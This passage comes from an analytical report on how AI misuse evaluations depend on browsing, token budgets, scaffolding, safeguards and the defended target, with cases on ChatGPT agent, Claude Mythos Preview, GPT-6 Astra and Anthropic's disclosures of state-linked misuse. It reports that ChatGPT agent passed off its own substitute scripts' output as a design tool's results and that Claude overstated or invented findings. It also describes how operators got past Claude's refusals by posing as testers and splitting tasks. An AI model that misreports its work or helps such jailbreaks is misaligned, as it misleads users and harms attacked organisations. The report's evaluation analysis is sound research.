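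SecureBio's own testers found a clearer difference between the agent and o3 on ten questions that rely mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model with o3's average chance on each question would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the gain is probably real. But choosing questions that o3 fails favours any other model. On virology questions that were hard for o3, the agent failed too.

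An accident during the tests showed how much a score can depend on the product's settings. While SecureBio was running two other question sets, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. Each set had only ten questions, so the size of the drop means little. But a tester who hadn't watched the agent work could have reported the low scores as the limit of its capability.

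OpenAI also asked seven experts to use a version of the agent without refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought less experienced users would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Most of the uplift they described was therefore for people more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's High threshold.

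Tools and training seem to have given the agent a modest advantage, mostly in literature search, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. Neither o3 nor the agent clearly met the definition of High, and OpenAI changed the rating because it decided not to wait for proof that the agent did.

### Looking things up

Browsing helps most when the missing information is in a document. It can also spoil a test because the model may find the answers online, which testers call contamination. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* shows how hard it is to distinguish this help from contamination. Deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, ran on an early version of o3 trained for browsing.

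| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking puzzles, college level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| ProtocolQA | 27% | 28% |
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 68% | 72% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (multiple choice) | 87% | 90% |

(OpenAI prints the two tacit-knowledge scores in the opposite order, but adds that browsing raised the score by 4 points.)

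The jump on the college-level puzzles is weak evidence of a big gain in hacking ability, because the puzzles came from public contests and the model often found published solutions. OpenAI recounted the results by single attempts and removed those in which the model had found hints or answers. The college-level score with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the professional-level score from 29.6% to 17.7%. Both lower scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. They are the better guide for judging an attack on a company's network, where the attacker has no published solution to copy, although a real attacker could still look up known flaws in the company's software.

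How much browsing helps also depends on the model. In its report on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) found that browsing added 7 points to o3's score on the tacit-knowledge test and nothing to o4-mini's. It also reported that o3, with browsing and no refusals, scored 43% on ProtocolQA, compared with 42% for the median expert. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove contamination, and o3's score had fallen below the median expert's.

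OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the hacking puzzles with browsing off. It gave every model the same Linux machine with standard hacking tools, and the agent did about as well as o3. This is a fair comparison of the two models and supports OpenAI's verdict that the agent's model was below High in cybersecurity, but it doesn't measure what the finished product, with its browser, could add.

### Code, tokens and repeated attempts

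Code execution lets a model run a program it has written, read the error message and correct the mistake, whereas in a chat window it can't find out whether the program works. In SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that involved writing code to design DNA fragments. It did much worse on a task that required a biological design tool. When it couldn't install the tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's. A user could easily mistake such a result for one the tool had checked.

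Each round of searching, running code and correcting mistakes uses tokens, so a tester's token limit can determine whether the model finishes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used one simple scaffold, raised the token limits far above the usual ones and let the models submit answers repeatedly. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary.

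| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
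| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

None of these five benchmarks measures misuse, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. But McFadyen and colleagues also tested ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A limit that was generous for one model can therefore be too low to show what its successor can do.

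McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low token budgets help assess misuse by people with few resources, and results at high budgets help assess misuse by well-resourced attackers. The token budget is therefore part of the description of the attacker. A test that stops at 64,000 tokens is weak evidence of what a state could do if it can use millions of tokens per attempt.

Extra attempts help most when the model gets feedback on which ones worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Someone breaking into a computer often learns immediately whether an attempt succeeded, while someone following a biological procedure may wait days. Extra computing may therefore help hackers more than it helps people making biological weapons, although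 the study didn't test this.

The score also depends on how testers count attempts. With browsing, deep research solved 29.6% of the professional puzzles on a single attempt and 70% when any of 12 attempts counted. If every attempt at every puzzle had an independent 29.6% chance of success, 12 attempts would have solved more than 98% of them (1 − 0.704¹²). The actual figure is lower because the model fails some puzzles every time. A reader who doesn't know the counting rule could take either 29.6% or 70% as the model's ability.

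### Scaffolding

Better scaffolding can raise a weak model's scores a lot. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that scaffolding roughly doubled a small model's results on tool-use tasks without further training. Many of the model's failures had been mechanical, such as sending a tool a badly formatted request or repeating a step, and the scaffold corrected some of them.

Strong models may need less scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares a plain chat setting, an ordinary coding agent and more elaborate scaffolds on machine-learning tasks. For capable models, hand-built additions such as separate planners and teams of workers often made the results worse. Moving from chat to an ordinary coding agent made more difference, but only for some models. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 did about equally well in both settings, while the final versions,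 which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, showed a clear gap.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive. If their interpretation is right, a chat test would have predicted fairly well what the preview versions could do as agents, but would have predicted poorly what the final versions could do. How much tools help depends on whether a developer has trained the model to use them, which is another reason OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent can't be neatly separated into the effects of tools and the effects of training.

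A scaffold's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of using more tokens. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), scaffolds raised scores on puzzle games with the model and its reasoning setting unchanged, but the higher-scoring scaffolds also cost more to run. The extra computing may have caused the improvement, or the better agents may have cost more because they got further and kept working.

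Commercial scaffolds are hard to describe fully because companies don't publish all the instructions and retry rules inside products such as Claude Code and Codex, and can change them between versions. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up AI models, therefore ties its results to particular versions and publishes the scripts used to run them. It also restarts any agent that quits before its time is up, which could affect the score and which a reader wouldn't guess from the model's name.

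### The novice test with safeguards on

The product also determines which safeguards the attacker faces. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI runs monitors that check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. It also restricts what the agent can download when it runs code.

OpenAI tested a pre-launch version of ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, on contractors who had science or engineering backgrounds outside biology. The contractors took two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats, one using search engines but no chatbot and the other using the agent.

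| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | −3 to +15 points |
| B | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −13 to +11 points |

(The intervals are approximate and follow from the margins of error that OpenAI published for each group.)

OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, defined in advance as 0.6 standard deviations, because tests for an effect larger than this were non-significant, with p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. A non-significant result doesn't usually rule out an effect that large, but these p-values are so close to 1 that the opposite tests, for an effect smaller than 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The conclusion is therefore reasonable, though borderline for quiz A, but a moderate gain remains possible.

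The quizzes tested the product with its safeguards on, so they can't show whether the High rating was right for the underlying model. They are evidence about whether novices could get dangerous help from the product in an hour, but in OpenAI's threat model an attacker would have to keep trying for weeks or months.

### Whose safeguard stopped the request

When another company builds a product on a developer's model, the product may have two sets of safeguards. A biology assistant might send each question to a hosted model, which can refuse it, and then pass any answer through its own filter. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, works out which set is responsible for any reduction in risk.

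Let P be 1 if the model's provider refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be 1 if the later filter adds a warning, removes part of the answer or refuses. The filter only acts on requests that the provider has let through, so the final result is:

I = P + (1 − P) × D

I is 1 if either safeguard intervened. Mahato defines selectivity as the share of risky requests that met an intervention minus the share of similar but harmless requests that did. It is 100 percentage points for a perfect system and zero for one that intervenes equally often on both. Selectivity is the exact sum of a part due to the provider and a part due to the filter.

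Two of the six studies in the July 2026 paper tested complete combinations of model and filter under rules fixed in advance. The earlier one paired Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three filters each, and two of the six combinations passed, both using Claude. But the provider's refusals alone had already stopped all 47 risky requests and 21 of 47 harmless ones, for a selectivity of 55.3 points. Of the filters in the two passing combinations, one added nothing, and the other intervened on two more harmless requests, lowering selectivity by 4.3 points.

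No risky request reached the filters, so this result doesn't show that they were useless. They had more room to help with Gemini, where the provider's refusals had zero selectivity. The two filters that stayed within the study's limit on blocking legitimate questions added 6.4 and 2.1 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

In the follow-up, Mahato ran the two successful combinations on 104 new pairs of requests. The provider refused 92 of the requests it should have refused and 31 of the harmless ones. One filter caught three more risky requests without blocking anything else. The other caught no more risky requests and intervened on 11 more harmless ones. Both combinations failed because they refused or intervened on more than 20% of the harmless requests, which was the study's limit.

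Mahato states that "uplift" here means a change in benchmark results compared with a reference form of access. Despite the paper's title, the study didn't measure whether people became more capable. It counted interventions but didn't assess what the answers contained. Mahato tried to check the answers with other AI models, but none was accurate enough, so the paper can't show whether an edited answer still included dangerous information.

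Mahato concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed access path, not just a named filter. With the same filter, one model was strongly protected and the other had almost no protection. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection without changing its filter.

### When a chat result no longer applies

Suppose a developer tests its model in a chat window, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and finds that it can't complete a long hacking task. Another company then connects the model to a browser and a code terminal and lets it use 10 million tokens. The weights are the same, but the developer's result no longer covers the product that people are using. The other company would need a new test, and so would the developer if it turned its own chat product into an agent. (European rules on updating model reports also cover some changes of tools.)

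Adding tools doesn't always make a system more dangerous. A broken tool or a clumsy scaffold can lower the system's scores, and the new product may have stricter monitoring than the old one. A developer therefore can't assume that the version with the most tools is the worst case. It has to test several set-ups, or test the product it intends to release and limit its claim to that product.

Model reports give only some of these conditions. For the hacking puzzles used to test ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists the machine, the number of attempts and the browsing setting, but doesn't give a token limit. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, also records that OpenAI didn't disclose the datasets for its cybersecurity tests.

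The missing details matter as much for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for biology and offers only to vetted organisations. OpenAI writes that this model beats GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks, often while using fewer tokens, so the gap between the two could depend on the token limit. The system card's risk tests again include ProtocolQA, where scores are hard to compare with earlier ones unless the reader knows whether browsing was on, how many tokens the model could use and what OpenAI did about answers found online.

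## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: claims about cyberattacks

A cyberattack has a particular victim, so a claim about how much AI helps the attacker needs to state how well the victim defends its systems. Claims about biological weapons can mostly omit this condition. Two prominent results from 2026 depend on this condition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, which concerns attacks on "hardened" systems, and then released a public version that completes very little of that work.

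### The simulated company network

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with weaknesses built in. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

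The table also includes the first result for GPT-5.5, from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*. Cooling Tower is a second cyber range, modelled on an industrial site.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
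| End of April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not finished |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No success reported |

"Mythos Preview" here refers to two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model. In early May, Axios could fairly describe GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos. Later that month, the newer Mythos checkpoint finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5. Readers comparing the two models therefore need to know which checkpoint AISI tested.

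Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as three successes against six more than a third of the time. The completion of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement.

| Condition | AISI's tests on The Last Ones |
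|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside the network, with initial access already provided |
| Instructions | Explicit direction to attack |
| Target | About 20 machines with known weaknesses |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Defenders | None, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Developer's safeguards | Not stated |

AISI doesn't state in either post which safeguards were active, if any, so it isn't clear whether a customer could have got the same results. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its success rates might have been higher with more tokens.

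### Adding the defenders

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can, without human help, attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. AISI says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It also notes that the earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower didn't show that the checkpoint was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

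Some invented figures show how much defenders could change the result. Suppose a model finishes a 32-step attack 30% of the time when nobody is watching, and a security team has a 3% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack goes unnoticed through all 32 steps about 38% of the time (0.97³²), which lowers the success rate from 30% to about 11%. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, the success rate falls to about 1%.

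Real detection isn't this regular, and a model might also behave more quietly if setting off alarms could end its attack. AISI's tests gave it no reason to. But the example shows why the target belongs in the formula for uplift:

U = P(success | attacker, model, access, surface, safeguards, target) − P(success | same attacker, baseline, same target)

This condition is easy to miss in news coverage. The Decoder's headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's safety agency* is accurate, but "all" means two ranges, neither with active defenders. The outlet's earlier article, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, gives the conditions and calls performance against well-defended systems an open question.

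Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues from the token results that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. This is a good argument for checking one's own software with AI, but it doesn't account for defences that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as monitoring and strict access controls, which AISI's ranges largely lack. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and responses to attacks.

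### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's thresholds, worded below as in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), do mention the target. A zero-day exploit is a way to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The last column is inferred from the wording and the risks OpenAI lists beside it.

| Level | What the model has to do | Target | Attacker implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations | "Reasonably hardened targets" | People who already carry out attacks and want to run more of them |
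| High, alternative | Automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not specified | The same |
| Critical | With tools but no human intervention, develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Anyone who can run the model with the right tools |
| Critical, alternative | Devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" from only a high-level goal | "Hardened targets" | Anyone who can state the goal |

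Unlike OpenAI's High threshold for biology, its cyber thresholds specify neither the attacker's skill nor a baseline. A cyber rating therefore describes what the model can do, not how much it improves a particular attacker's chances of success.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work, and that the wording of the High threshold could miss this. It also calls that wording vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. The first criticism is the most serious, because a skilled team could gain a lot from a model that still needs its guidance.

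OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives another description of High, under which a model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. Including assistance addresses part of the criticism. But developing exploits against well-defended systems sounds much like Critical, except that Critical requires them across many systems and without human intervention. OpenAI may change the wordings again, since it said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

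### The evidence for Astra's rating

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Between the two statements, OpenAI went from lacking proof of safety to having found evidence of the capability.

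OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised the work but couldn't offer ideas.

Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Adapting the attack to that release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours and required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

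Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risk, got a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It tested without public internet access, which may partly explain why the two testers' results differed. They may also have meant different things by "hardened", which OpenAI's threshold table doesn't define.

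On a strict reading, the published evidence for "many hardened real-world critical systems" is thin, because OpenAI describes successful attacks on only two hardened products in detail. The rating is still a reasonable precaution, because rating Astra as High would have called for weaker protections for a model that had already broken into the official release of a major browser.

### The public version and the vetted version

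OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applies the Critical rating to Astra "with the right tools and access". When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, most users got a version with refusals, classifiers and monitoring. For advanced cyber work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. Individual members must turn on extra account security. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a stricter version than the general public does.

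OpenAI compared standard access with Daybreak Blue on tasks that defenders need to do:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a test exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it with permission | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its standard version completed slightly fewer of these tasks. The standard scores therefore measure the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Daybreak Blue also has limits. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests outside the programme's purpose.

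OpenAI's claims for the two groups are easier to check when written out separately:

- **Public users.** In September 2026, the default version of Astra, with its safeguards on, completed 2.4% of test-exploit tasks. OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from malicious users.
- **Vetted users.** With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of the same tasks. OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security and monitoring to keep this version away from attackers.

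The comparison behind the 2.4% tested ordinary defensive work, so it doesn't show what a determined attacker could get. Separate jailbreak tests are more relevant. In a test without the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers would have to stop the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. Four outside companies then tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them.

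The claim for vetted users also depends on who controls the account. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen accounts and use outside the approved purpose. Someone who took over a verified defender's account would have access to the version that scored 92%, at least until OpenAI's monitoring detected it.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A note explains that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access. A reader who missed the note would think the public version offers this capability, which it mostly withholds. OpenAI also thinks the score may be inflated because Astra could recall some old flaws from its training.

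### Why the attacker's skill matters differently

In the Active Site trial, novices had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves. A cyber agent can do many of the steps itself, so an unskilled attacker needs to understand less of the work. If Astra fully met the second wording of the Critical threshold, an attacker would only have to give it a goal.

Skilled attackers may gain the most per attempt. In AISI's tests, the model started with access to the target network, and an experienced group is more likely to get that access in a real attack. Such a group can also choose a worthwhile target and recognise when the model is making no progress. State-linked groups have already used commercial AI accounts in real attacks.

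Novices may still cause more total harm than skilled teams, as Anterola and colleagues estimated for public access to a model like Mythos Preview. Defences probably also stop novices more often than skilled teams. A novice with an AI agent might break into a small firm with outdated software but not a bank, while a skilled team with the same agent might get into both.

Restricting access is also harder to justify than in biology because so many defenders need the same functions as attackers. People who maintain a company's software have to find its flaws and often prove that an attacker could use them. Blocking that work for everyone would give the public some protection, but it would also make it harder for defenders to find and fix flaws that attackers already know about. Virologists have a similar complaint about biology classifiers, but far more organisations defend software than study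 pathogens.

The safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but in the API the task stops.

### How long restricted access stays informative

Restricting a model keeps its capability from attackers only until they can get the same capability elsewhere, such as from an open-weight model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on cyber tasks* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

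The range combines results from different kinds of test. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, which tests a long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models even then, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months.

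Counting 4 to 7 months from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April gives early August to early November 2026. The same calculation for Astra gives January to April 2027. These dates are rough, because AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A newer test fits the estimate so far. The British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot AI released K3 in July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a large gap was to be expected. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and K3's safeguards didn't block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

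Closed rivals can catch up much sooner. GPT-5.5 came close to the first Mythos Preview result on The Last Ones within about three weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics found this reassuring, because GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe. But OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5 and ban its users, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download an equally capable model.

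Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts could make a weaker model more useful than you would expect from its average score, though they won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

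When an open-weight model catches up with Astra, OpenAI's claim that the public version refuses most exploit work could still be true, but it would be much less useful to a company estimating its chances of being attacked. A claim that relies on restricted access should therefore include the name of the best open-weight model at the time and be checked again when a better one appears.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Slow vetting leaves them less of that time. If the lag is five months and a hospital's security team waits two months for access, the team has three months to find and fix the hospital's security flaws before attackers can download a comparable model.

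## State-linked operators using commercial AI accounts

Two disclosures by Anthropic show that state-linked hackers and researchers have used public AI products rather than a model they had stolen or built, so the safeguards on those products matter for capable attackers too. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that ran on its ordinary coding product. In September 2026, it described more espionage and five biological research projects, most of which had some tie to a state. The disclosures are good evidence of how such people reach a model, but much weaker evidence of how much the model helped them.

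### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in this attribution. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

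The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. Some coverage treated all the targets as break-ins. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

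The operators got around Claude's refusal training by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign through its monitoring, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

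It isn't clear what the 80 to 90% measures. Anthropic says it analysed the pace of activity and the volume of requests, but it doesn't explain the calculation. By time alone, Claude's share in that example would be about 96%. But the estimate seems to leave out the software framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build this framework and that it was the hardest part of the system.

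Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't measure uplift. Suppose Claude runs a standard scanning program that the group would otherwise have run itself. Claude's share rises, but the group's chance of breaking in stays the same. Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people is closer to a comparison of the campaign with and without Claude, although it concerns labour rather than success.

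AI can make an attacker more dangerous even if it only saves labour. In a hypothetical example, a group breaks into one in ten of its targets with or without AI, but AI lets it attack 30 organisations instead of 10. The uplift per attempt is zero, but the expected number of break-ins rises from one to three. For a group that already has skilled hackers, being able to attack more targets may be the main benefit of AI.

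The operators also saved less work than the percentage suggests, because they had to check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

### The dispute over the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. He also said the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. He put the likely operational impact at zero, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately, so only its partners could check the account. Anthropic later published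 indicators for several of its September 2026 cases.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the group could have done with standard tools. This is the most important gap, because it leaves no baseline for measuring what AI added.

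Other critics doubted the whole story. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else does. Tentler's objection is weaker now, because newer models took over undefended practice networks without human help in controlled tests in 2026. Those tests don't prove what a 2025 model did, but they make Anthropic's description less surprising.

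Anthropic also made a mistake that favoured its argument. In its summary, it first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic treats the request rate as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, so software must have sent them, but the rate doesn't show how many of the decisions the model made.

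As evidence of who was responsible, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since private contractors keep them too. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose, so outsiders can't fully assess the attribution.

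Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model instead of a private one, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. No published evidence supports that motive. The later cases also make the choice look less odd, because other espionage groups used Claude too.

### Espionage and hacktivism in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report, includes these three hacking operations:

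| Operator | Anthropic's description | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Espionage consistent with a Russian state group; Anthropic cites public reporting that links the operator to the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted |
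| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist using stolen API keys | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 entered |

GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft described the group's method of infecting hotel guests' devices. This gives some outside support to the account of the attack, but not to Anthropic's account of how much Claude contributed.

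GTG-10007 shows how uncertain the label "state-linked" can be. Its operators collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, and they scanned foreign governments' networks. But Anthropic doesn't name a state sponsor, and one of the students was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a private company.

Anthropic concludes from cases like these that skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, and that AI gives criminals and activists the same advanced capabilities as states. The first claim is plausible, since one activist got into at least 14 organisations. The second goes further than the evidence, because the activist mostly attacked political parties, media and the companies that supplied their software, while the Russian operators went after ministries and defence bodies. Anthropic also says it selected its most notable cases, so they can't show what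 a typical activist can do with Claude.

In this report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth, but has no record of the same attackers working without AI, so its claim that such campaigns would previously have required teams of operators is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

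### The pathogen and toxin research

Much of the press coverage of the September report focused on biology. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described five cases of Anthropic's models "being used to develop biological weapons", but Anthropic had written that the uses "could support" such development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, described the people as working scientists, and stated that "We do not assert that they intended harm."

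The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more careful about intent, but "blocked" describes only part of what happened. Anthropic banned the accounts after it found them, but its classifiers had already let much of the work through.

| Research | Tie to a state | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | State-sponsored grant; work planned at a military institute | Blocked the original grant requests |
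| Adapting bird flu to mammals | None stated | Confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How smallpox-related viruses evade immunity | State-associated laboratory | Let Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | State-supported programme | Largely let it through |
| Redesigning toxins | National research programme | Largely let it through |

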